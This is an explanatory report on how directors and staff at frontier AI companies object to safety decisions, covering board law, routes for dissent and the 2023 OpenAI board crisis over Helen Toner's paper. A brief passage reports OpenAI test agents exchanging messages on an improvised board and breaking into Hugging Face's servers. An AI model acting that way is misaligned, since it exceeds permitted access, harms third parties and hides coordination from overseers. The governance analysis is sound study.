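# Dissent over safety inside AI companies: directors, researchers and how companies handle their criticism

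## Directors, staff and the ways they can object

Dissent inside an AI company is an objection by a director or employee to one of the company's decisions or practices, whether or not the company has broken any law. The companies discussed here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few others that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Their staff and directors sometimes conclude that a launch is too hasty or the testing inadequate. Some tell only their manager, while others have gone public. In 2023, a research paper by an OpenAI director led to a dispute at the company. The effect of an objection depends largely on who hears it and what that person has the power to do.

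### What a board does, and for whom

A company's board of directors oversees the managers who run it. The board picks the chief executive, whose team hires and manages everyone else, as Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account of its own unusual structure. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, wherever their offices are, so Delaware's rules govern most of the boards relevant to this report.

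Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board normally decides by majority vote. A single director who thinks a launch is reckless can question it and vote against it, but cannot order a delay alone. Directors also depend on the people they supervise, because part-time directors have little other information. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. Delaware expects directors to read these reports critically, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, but its courts intervene only when directors have departed drastically from what a careful person would do. Stockholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason.

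Every director has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and to be loyal to the organisation or, if it is a nonprofit, to its charitable purpose. What loyalty requires depends on the organisation's legal form.

In an ordinary company, directors may weigh the interests of customers or the public only so far as this helps the stockholders financially, as the law firm Cooley noted in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is such a company. Its directors can still vote to hold back a dangerous model, but they have to justify the delay by the company's own interests. Such reasons are easy to find, since releasing the model could lead to lawsuits, action by regulators or the loss of customers.

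Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director satisfies this duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the duty, but stockholders can if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

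In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery issued its first written ruling on what these directors owe stockholders when control of the company changes hands. It dismissed the claim, partly because the plaintiffs challenged only the financial side of the deal and never alleged that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the public benefit or the other people affected. Cooley advises boards to record that they weighed stockholders' financial interests, the public benefit and the interests of those other people. If that advice is right, a prudent board should want to see a researcher's memo about skipped safety tests before a launch, and ignoring it could be hard to explain later.

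The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's operating company, has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. Those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", and Delaware's attorney general represents them, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Foundation appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, these directors must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

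On paper, no other form puts safety so firmly first. Yet nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the operating company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026. The campaign group Not For Private Gain pointed out in its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) that OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". Cutting a test short is plainly a safety decision, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would count setting the launch date that forces the cut as one too.

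Anthropic has a trust instead of a nonprofit parent. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its stock market listing, the company wrote that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. However, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust elects only three of the seven directors and other stockholders elect three, with the founders holding 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

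Directors rarely take launch decisions themselves. At OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the safety committee can intervene. Who has the last word at Anthropic is not clear from its prospectus, Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

### What only insiders see

Staff are the first to see test results and security lapses, and often the only people who do. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), most of what the public knows about a developer's practices is what the developer chose or had to disclose. The report cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness. They averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what the company does to reduce them. Even when a company brings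 in outside testers, readers may not learn how long the testers had with the model or who paid them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) responds to the same imbalance between what developers and outsiders know by proposing that developers report safety-critical information to governments and to one another.

An incident at OpenAI shows how long disclosure can take. According to Not For Private Gain, a team there noticed in May 2026 that AI agents from separate test environments were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but the team did not understand what this meant. OpenAI told the public in July, after agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The safety committee's own interventions are nearly as hard for outsiders to learn about. Kolter testified in a lawsuit that the committee had twice formally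 requested a delay to a model, but the dates and reasons are not public.

Insiders also have reasons to keep quiet. Everyone who works at a company benefits from a launch or a rise in its value, which gives staff a motive to censor themselves, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The law gives them another reason, because evidence that a company knew of a harm and did nothing may later help to prove negligence. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer not to have the written warnings that its safety team most needs.

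### Objections to lawful decisions

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. It only partly overlaps with dissent. For example, a researcher who argues in a meeting that a model needs another month of tests is dissenting but not whistleblowing.

Many legal protections cover only people who report lawbreaking. Bommasani and colleagues observed that a company can create a real risk by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy, yet violate no law. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, similarly argues that ordinary protections will cover illegal acts once a statute defines them, but that the novel risks of AI may call for more protection.

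A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards before training or release can proceed. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as real help with making a biological weapon, and commits the company to test for them and to hold a model back if its safeguards are inadequate.

Twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

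California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so breaking a promise in that framework can also break the law. Some US and EU law now covers AI staff who report concerns. But companies write their own frameworks, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a second document to meet the Californian and European rules, which Not For Private Gain found weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework. The older text commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, while under the newer one OpenAI "may" seek outside input. An employee who sees the company break a promise that appears only in the older text has a serious grievance but perhaps no violation to report. Many of researchers' concerns, such as how much testing is enough, are also matters of judgement that no document settles.

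### Exit, voice and the routes between them

The usual terms for this situation come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or complain and try to repair it (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that stops them from leaving at once, which gives voice time to work. The possibility of exit still helps voice, because managers listen more to someone who might leave.

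Hirschman also saw that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics. When an organisation's output affects everyone, people who leave are still affected by it. Someone who quits over a dangerous model still faces the consequences if the company releases it, so their real choice is between speaking from inside the company and speaking from outside.

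In practice there are at least seven ways to speak, listed here in rough order of publicity.

| Route | Who hears it | What the speaker risks |
|---|---|---|
| Argument with a manager | The manager, perhaps the team | Goodwill, good assignments, a promotion |
| Formal internal report | Compliance, legal or safety officers | A name as a troublemaker; colleagues may guess who wrote an anonymous report |
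| Appeal to the board | Directors or a board committee | The anger of the executives whom the appeal bypasses |
| Research paper | Company reviewers, then other researchers | A long delay or a refusal; friction with managers |
| Public statement while employed | Anyone, including customers and rivals | Dismissal; a claim for breach of confidentiality |
| Resignation with reasons | Former colleagues, the press, the public | Salary, shares not yet earned, access to information |
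| Disclosure to a regulator or the press | Officials with legal powers, or a journalist and readers | Dismissal and legal action, unless a statute protects the report |

In a hypothetical case, a researcher named Ines works on a new model that her company planned to test for three weeks to find out whether it could carry out serious cyberattacks. Management brought the launch forward, and the tests stopped after nine days. In its framework, the company promises to test models before release but sets no minimum length for the tests. Ines cannot show that the model is dangerous, but she objects that nobody knows whether it is.

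A researcher who objects to a launch date might settle the matter in a ten-minute talk with her manager. She may learn that the results had stopped changing after a week and that she is wrong. If she is right, the manager may have no say over the date, and the conversation leaves no record.

A formal report leaves a record, and someone has to decide how to respond. Microsoft's framework lets employees raise concerns about how the company applies it, anonymously if they wish, and with protection from retaliation such as dismissal or demotion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 75% for "speak-up culture" based on that passage. The score reflects a written commitment and doesn't show how Microsoft handles reports in practice. Anonymity would also do little to protect an employee who reported a problem with tests that only four people ran.

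If Ines writes to the board, she reaches people who can overrule the chief executive. They will ask management for its side, and management holds most of the evidence. A director who shares her worry can demand the full test results, vote against the launch and ask for the minutes to record that vote. If outvoted, the director must decide, as Ines must, whether to take the matter outside the company, but also has fiduciary duties to consider.

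A research paper would turn her complaint into the general finding that short tests of this kind miss abilities that longer ones reveal. It might pass publication review, the company's approval process for papers and posts by its staff, if it left out the product's name. The paper could improve testing across the industry, but it would probably appear months after the launch.

An employee who posts under her own name while still at the company could reach customers and legislators before launch day. But the post would also reveal internal information, which the company could treat as a breach of her contract. An open letter spreads the risk among many people, but when dozens sign, they tend to request general reforms rather than something as specific as twelve more days of testing.

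An employee who resigns over safety is more believable because she has given up pay to object. But her contract may contain a non-disparagement clause, which forbids her to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. Once she leaves, she also can no longer check whether her former colleagues finished the safety tests.

A report to a regulator can be quieter than a research paper, but it stands at the far end of the list because the company no longer controls how the matter is handled. Ines wants to make a protected disclosure, a report for which the law forbids retaliation if its content, recipient and author meet the statute's conditions. If the company had promised three weeks of tests in the framework it published under California's law, she could point to a violation. It did not, so she would have to argue that the release itself is dangerous, and the missing twelve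 days of tests might have produced the evidence for that. A journalist would not need her to name a broken rule and could run the story that week, but whistleblower statutes are least likely to cover reports to journalists.

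## The dispute over Helen Toner's paper at OpenAI, 2023

In October 2023 Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a research paper that compared how OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had tried to show that they were careful, and it judged Anthropic more favorably. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the paper had damaged the company, and senior leaders discussed removing Toner. On 17 November she and three other directors fired Altman. Almost all of OpenAI's staff then threatened to resign, Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. Testimony that former directors and executives have since given in a lawsuit suggests the paper was less important than it seemed at the time.

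### What Toner and her co-authors wrote

Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and had joined OpenAI's board in 2021. She wrote *Decoding Intentions* (2023) with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels as part of her Georgetown job. *Decoding Intentions* mainly advises policymakers on the problem of trusting promises to develop AI responsibly. Any government or company can make such a promise, and if it requires no sacrifice, a careless developer will make it too.

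The answer in "Decoding Intentions" is the costly signal, a statement or act that is credible because making it or going back on it would hurt the sender politically, financially or in reputation. CSET's summary of the paper lists four kinds. Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break. Sunk costs are incurred at the start, such as the money spent on a testing facility. Installment costs come later, for example when a developer agrees to continuing checks on its systems. Reducible costs are also incurred at the start, but the sender can offset them over time. For example, a company that invests in interpretable models may end up with a better product.

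These signals are credible for different reasons. A company gives up nothing when it makes a promise, so the promise is credible only to the extent that breaking it would cause the company trouble. Money already spent shows that the company was willing to pay, but doesn't prevent it from being careless later.

Three case studies apply the idea. One is about military AI and another about governments that promote "democratic AI". Only the third deals with companies, using one example from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios (2023) that the authors "were primarily looking at government entities".

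The OpenAI example in *Decoding Intentions* is the system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's risks that the company published when it launched the model in March 2023. The paper says that researchers received the card well, but that it seemed to have done less to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety. It blames the release of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview". It ran on an older model that customers already used, which the paper presumes was why OpenAI had not published such detailed safety tests for it. ChatGPT's success alarmed other technology companies, and some tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. Google, for instance, created a fast track called the "green lane". The paper describes this as strikingly similar to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. It also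 lists complaints others had made about OpenAI, including over copyright, the working conditions of people who label data, and users' ability to get around the models' safety controls.

Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. The authors classed the revenue it gave up as an installment cost. They thought the delay made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible because it showed the company was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release "appeared to spur".

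"Decoding Intentions" is mild as public criticism. It does not accuse OpenAI of breaking a law or releasing a dangerous model, and it relies on public information. But it compares OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, so anyone could now cite an OpenAI director for the view that her company had set off a careless race and that its closest rival had behaved better. The paper also praises Anthropic for giving up revenue by delaying a launch, though outsiders do not know how much money an earlier launch would have made. Murdick said "the jury is still out" on how well such signals by companies work.

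### The complaint and the talk of removing her

Altman reprimanded Toner and then described the conversation in an email that the New York Times obtained. *OpenAI the Battle of the Board* (Mowshowitz, 2023), a commentary written days after the events, quotes the newspaper's account at length. Altman wrote that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating the data the company had used to build its technology. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI. Altman was not satisfied and wrote in the email, "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a ..."

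Mowshowitz thought Altman's reference to the investigation made no sense, given the paper's contents. That goes a little too far, because the paper does mention the copyright complaints, which also concern training data, though only in half a sentence and as other people's criticism. The more serious part of Altman's complaint was about who had written the paper. An agency investigating a company might reasonably pay more attention to one of the company's directors than to an outside academic. Whether a director was entitled to publish such a paper is a separate question.

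Senior leaders then discussed whether Toner should be removed, according to the Times. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder and director. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he testified that he had discussed her removal with Altman and "at least at one point" had supported it. He called the paper "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He remembered that it praised Anthropic, but not what it criticised.

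Sutskever's support mattered because the board had shrunk to six members after three directors left. The six were Altman; Greg Brockman, the chairman; Sutskever; Toner; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. A majority of four could remove any director by written consent, without a formal meeting or prior warning. If Brockman and Sutskever voted with Altman, the three would need only D'Angelo or McCauley to remove Toner, and would then hold a majority of the five remaining seats.

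The Wall Street Journal later reported an allegation that Altman had told one director that another wanted Toner off the board, which was untrue. If he did, the claim might have helped him win the missing vote, but the two directors could easily have discovered that it was false by talking to each other.

### Five days in November

On 17 November Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and to remove him and Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Altman had learned of the decision a few minutes earlier, on a video call. He said in court that the directors repeated the phrase about candour and refused to explain it, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge's live log of the trial. He also said that he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would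 cause chaos, and that they replied that it was too late to stop.

The directors gave the staff hardly more explanation than they gave Altman. They may have been protecting a source. Much of their evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom they had just made interim chief executive. According to a later Wall Street Journal account, cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, the directors counted on Murati's support but felt unable to reveal her part. Mowshowitz pointed out that this did not explain why they kept their reasons from Murati herself. The directors may also have doubted that an explanation would help. In 2023 Mowshowitz argued that people who hear ten small examples of dishonesty tend to judge the case by the weakest one.

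The directors' position collapsed over the weekend. OpenAI's executives told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. Mowshowitz defended Toner's remark as a reasonable view of what might happen if Altman returned with full control of the board.

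Sutskever also described talks about a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other first. He was "very unhappy" about it, but the other directors were much more open to it, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On 19 November the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. On 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

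In Hirschman's terms, the staff used the threat of exit to overrule the directors. About 97% of them signed the threat to leave, but it is unclear how many believed that Altman had been honest with the board. Most could not have known what the dispute was about, but they knew that their jobs were at risk, as was a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Others no doubt admired him and thought the board had behaved badly. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

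Altman was reinstated on 22 November under a new board of three: D'Angelo, the economist Lawrence Summers, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. Altman and Brockman did not get theirs back at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation. At the trial, he said one of his conditions for returning was that the old board be replaced by one that "would work with me", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

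These events tested one of OpenAI's own costly signals. Murdick told Axios that Altman had often reassured governments by pointing out that the board could fire him. In the language of Toner's paper, OpenAI had tied its hands. The directors did have the legal power to fire him, but they couldn't make his removal last once the staff and Microsoft were prepared to rebuild the company elsewhere.

### The investigation and the quarrel of 2024

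The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, part of which appears in the forum discussion *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved too quickly for a full inquiry, had given key stakeholders no notice, and had not let Altman respond to their concerns.

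Each side could find support in this. The finding that removal was not mandatory does not mean that the directors were wrong about Altman, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts. The criticism of their procedure is harder to answer, and both Sutskever and Murati later agreed with it.

Altman rejoined the board that month. According to the New Yorker, OpenAI released no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that her biggest worry about the aftermath was that the company had not told the public what really happened, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Zilis is close to Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and is the mother of some of his children. But her complaint is easy to check, since outsiders have only OpenAI's summary and cannot tell what evidence WilmerHale relied on.

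In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner gave her first detailed account. She said that Altman had not told the board in advance about ChatGPT's release or about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Two executives had also described "psychological abuse" to the directors and supplied screenshots. The commentary *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* clarifies that Altman withheld information about ChatGPT and the fund but did not lie about them. Altman later said that he had held the fund temporarily for tax reasons and never received money from it.

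The same month, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies must not govern themselves. Their time on OpenAI's board had convinced them that designing a company to resist pressure from investors was not enough without regulation. Taylor and Summers replied in the magazine that they did not accept this account, citing WilmerHale's finding that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety.

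That finding contradicts Toner and McCauley less than it seems to, because they complained that directors cannot supervise safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. They did not claim to have fired Altman over a particular dangerous model.

### What the witnesses said under oath

Most of the sworn evidence comes from Musk v. Altman. Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. He wanted the court to remove Altman. His lawyers used the former directors' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) noted. They had reason to bring out the most damaging testimony, and Musk's own AI company competes with OpenAI.

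The most important document is Sutskever's 52-page memo to the independent directors. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that the directors had asked him for the memo after earlier conversations. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about his conduct "disappear".

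Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) described Sutskever's appearance in court on 11 May. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote. In his deposition, he said he had waited because removal was not feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only when several directors left.

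OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, used the deposition to show how little of the memo Sutskever had checked. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo included claims about why Altman had left the startup incubator Y Combinator, which Murati had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about them. He also had not spoken to several other people the memo named as witnesses, and he knew of no director who had. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He now thought that second-hand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation", and that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

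One episode in Sutskever's memo is directly about safety. An internal board at OpenAI reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a model to skip that review, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. The memo made the same accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, under a heading about lying to Murati. But Sutskever had never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. By 2025 Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he said he had thought he knew at the time.

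Murati's testimony supports the accusation, because she was the person Altman had spoken to. A director has good reason to be alarmed by such an allegation. The directors could also have tested it in one conversation with Kwon, and his answer would have given them a concrete case to put to the staff.

Toner testified by video. She said the starting point was when Sutskever approached her and confided his concerns. Ortutay and O'Brien reported her as saying that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that involved Altman's honesty and his "resistance of board oversight". Her best-known example was that she had learned about ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. She said this had not surprised her because she was used to the board not knowing much. Zilis, also a director at the time, said the whole board had objected to learning about the launch this way. Zilis was testifying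 for Musk but had sent Altman a friendly message after his dismissal, so her support on this point carries some weight.

McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported were resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified. She also said that staff had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty and that the stakes for safety were about to become much higher.

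Murati was as critical of the board as of Altman. She said that Altman had undermined her, set executives against each other and told people what they wanted to hear, and that such problems continued after he returned. Yet she had wanted him back. Robertson and colleagues reported her view that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the directors had neither followed a trustworthy process nor been open about their reasons. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judged that the documents mostly confused Murati's own story. The confusion is understandable, because she had supplied the evidence for removing Altman and then supported his return. These positions are compatible, however, if she thought that Altman managed badly but that the company would not survive his sudden departure.

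Altman denied being dishonest and would not concede that he was dismissed for lying. He blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board. He and Toner agree that trust had collapsed, but disagree about whether he had caused this by misleading people.

The trial did not settle whether Altman had lied to his directors or whether they were right to fire him. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to WMOT (2026). The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted its finding the same day. She dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* pointed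 out that the case ended without a ruling on the merits.

### Cause, pretext or occasion

In the first days after Altman was fired, many New York Times readers thought the quarrel over the paper was the cause. Mowshowitz called the attempt to remove Toner "a smoking gun", although he also listed many other grievances. Some of his readers objected that the newspaper had only implied the connection. Later evidence supports them. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman since 2022, long before the paper appeared, and neither Toner nor McCauley listed the paper among the board's main concerns in the testimony that journalists reported. Sutskever, whose vote was decisive, also thought that Toner had behaved almost inappropriately over the paper, so he is very unlikely to have voted to fire Altman in order to defend her right to publish.

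A second theory is that the paper gave Altman a pretext to take control of the board. The essayist Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted during the crisis, described it as "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read". On this view, Altman wanted Toner off the board because he could then gain a majority and fill the vacancies with allies. The voting numbers and the alleged lie about another director's opinion make this plausible, but Gwern was inferring Altman's intentions from his incentives. Sutskever also disliked the paper, though he was hardly an ally of Altman's by then. Altman could have been sincerely angry about the paper and also have seen what he would gain from Toner's departure, and the published evidence doesn't distinguish between the two motives.

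OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, hinted at a third explanation, that the problem was Toner's sympathy for Anthropic. During the deposition she asked about the paper, the merger talks and Toner's past association with the foundation Open Philanthropy. She then established that Holden Karnofsky, who had also been associated with the foundation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These connections might explain why colleagues were bothered by the paper's praise for Anthropic, but they don't explain Altman's firing. Sutskever wanted Altman removed but opposed the merger, and the accusations in his memo came from inside OpenAI.

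The paper probably gave directors who already distrusted Altman an occasion to compare notes. Toner said in the 2024 interview that Altman could explain any single incident, but that the incidents added up, and that the board had already been considering what to do about him. If Altman did misreport a colleague's view of her, the directors now had an example they could check among themselves, without relying on Murati's screenshots. This part of the story still depends on press reports rather than published testimony, so it is less certain than the long history of distrust.

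The dispute may also have affected when the board removed Altman. Sutskever had waited at least a year for a board that might do so, and by autumn 2023 he had one, by a margin of a single vote. Toner was one of the four directors in that majority. If she had been forced out and Altman had filled the empty seats, the chance to remove him would probably have been lost.

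## What a company director may say in public

Helen Toner probably broke no law by publishing a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. She relied on public information, and a Delaware judge has written that a board may not silence a director just because the other members dislike what she says. A director risks legal trouble if she reveals confidential information or knowingly damages the company. But even a director who has the right to criticise her company in public may achieve more by other means, such as resigning and explaining why, which can also make the dispute public.

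### How far a dissenting director can go

A director's duty of loyalty does not rule out all public criticism of the company, even though it requires the director to advance the company's interests and refrain from harming it. Vice Chancellor Noble of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, explained why in *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* (2012), a case about a director who had gone much further than Toner.

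Shocking Technologies was a Californian start-up developing materials to protect electronics from static electricity. By 2011 it had almost no revenue and was running out of cash. Simon Michael, an investor with a seat on the board, thought the chief executive was asking for too much pay and had too much control over the other directors. Michael's class of investors had supplied about 60% of the capital but could choose only one of six directors, and he wanted a second seat for them. His colleagues reacted with hostility, and one sent him an email full of profanity.

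Michael then turned to Littelfuse, a manufacturer that had the right to buy another $3 million of shares before 5 December. He urged its representative to hold the money back and told him the company had no other prospective investor. He hoped the shortage of cash would force the chief executive to give in. Littelfuse bought the shares anyway.

Noble ruled that Michael had been disloyal by trying to cut off money that the company needed to survive and by giving confidential information to an investor who could use it to bargain. Michael's wish for a better board did not excuse him. Noble thought that even a wholly altruistic director would have had difficulty reconciling such conduct with loyalty, a remark that is relevant to anyone considering leaking a document to stop a dangerous launch. The company won no damages, though, because it could not prove that the disloyal acts had caused it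 any loss.

The judge wrote that a majority "may not muzzle a minority board member" out of dislike for her opinions, and that a dissident has "significant freedom" to challenge the majority and share her concerns with other shareholders. He extended this protection to Michael, who had openly attacked the management at a stockholders' meeting. The quarrel discouraged Littelfuse from investing perhaps another $10 million to $15 million, but the judge treated this loss as an unfortunate result of legitimate debate. A director's criticism can therefore cost a company a lot of money without breaching her duties.

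It is less clear how far this freedom covers statements to people outside the company. Michael was addressing stockholders, who have a say in who runs the business, whereas Toner was writing for policymakers and other readers. The judge also admitted that it is hard to tell acceptable harm from unacceptable harm, since a loyal director may reasonably accept some damage now for a benefit later.

### Leaks, criticism and praise for a rival

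Suppose Ines, the researcher whose company stopped its cyberattack tests after nine days instead of three weeks, sends the board a memo. A director who agrees with her cannot simply post it online. Lawyers generally accept that keeping board information confidential is part of the duty of loyalty, according to JD Supra's *Practical Tips on Board Confidentiality*, but Delaware law does not clearly define which information is confidential.

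In 2013 the investor Bill Ackman, a director of the retailer J.C. Penney, outraged his colleagues by making the board's deliberations public. *Address Boardroom Confidentiality*, a commentary on the affair by the law firm Akin Gump, pointed out that few companies expressly barred directors from disclosing what they heard in the boardroom. Boards had few remedies against directors who did so, such as declining to renominate them at the next election. The firm advised companies to adopt a policy that forbids disclosure unless the law requires it or the board approves.

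Such a policy can affect a court's ruling. In a case described in Taft's *Recent Restatement on Scope of Director Sharing of Company Information*, investors linked to Carl Icahn wanted to see privileged information that their board nominee had received. The court refused, partly because the director had agreed to the company's code of conduct and so could not reasonably have believed he was free to share the information.

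Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains A Director's Duty Of Loyalty* noted that nothing Michael revealed concerned wrongdoing, which limits the ruling as a precedent. A director who revealed that her company had lied to the government about a safety test might have a stronger defence than he did. Ines's memo is a harder case, because it describes a worrying decision that may have been lawful.

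Toner based her criticism on public facts, which avoids the problem of confidentiality. She did not try to cut off OpenAI's funding or ask anyone to stop dealing with it. But readers expect a director to know more than she writes, so they may take a remark about a public event as a hint about private ones. Citing newspapers will not prevent this. If a director has criticised two launches, readers can also take her silence about a third as a signal.

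Praising a competitor is not necessarily disloyal, though it looks more disloyal than other public comments. Noble condemned confidential help for a party whose interests conflicted with the company's at that moment. When Toner and her co-authors approved of Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot, Anthropic gained an endorsement but no information. A director who owned shares in the rival would be in a much worse position, since she could profit from her praise. The connections that OpenAI's lawyer later raised at Ilya Sutskever's deposition were a foundation and a marriage, which are very different from a financial stake.

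Still, the published praise of Anthropic became awkward within weeks, when OpenAI's board discussed merging with the company. A director who has written that a rival is more credible can vote on such a deal, but her colleagues have reason to ask whether she had already made up her mind. She would do well to raise the subject herself and let someone else lead the talks.

### When the organisation has a mission

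Shocking Technologies was a for-profit company, while Toner sat on the board of a charity. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk v. Altman that a nonprofit's directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, and that it has no owners for whom they should be making money, The Mendocino Voice reported.

If a director publishes an article that embarrasses the company or helps a competitor, that harm therefore counts only if the mission suffers. A paper that helps governments tell sincere safety promises from empty ones could plausibly benefit humanity, whom OpenAI's nonprofit exists to serve. The same paper could damage the mission if it weakened an organisation more careful than whoever would replace it. Directors can honestly disagree about that, as OpenAI's did in November 2023 over whether the company's destruction could ever be consistent with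 its mission.

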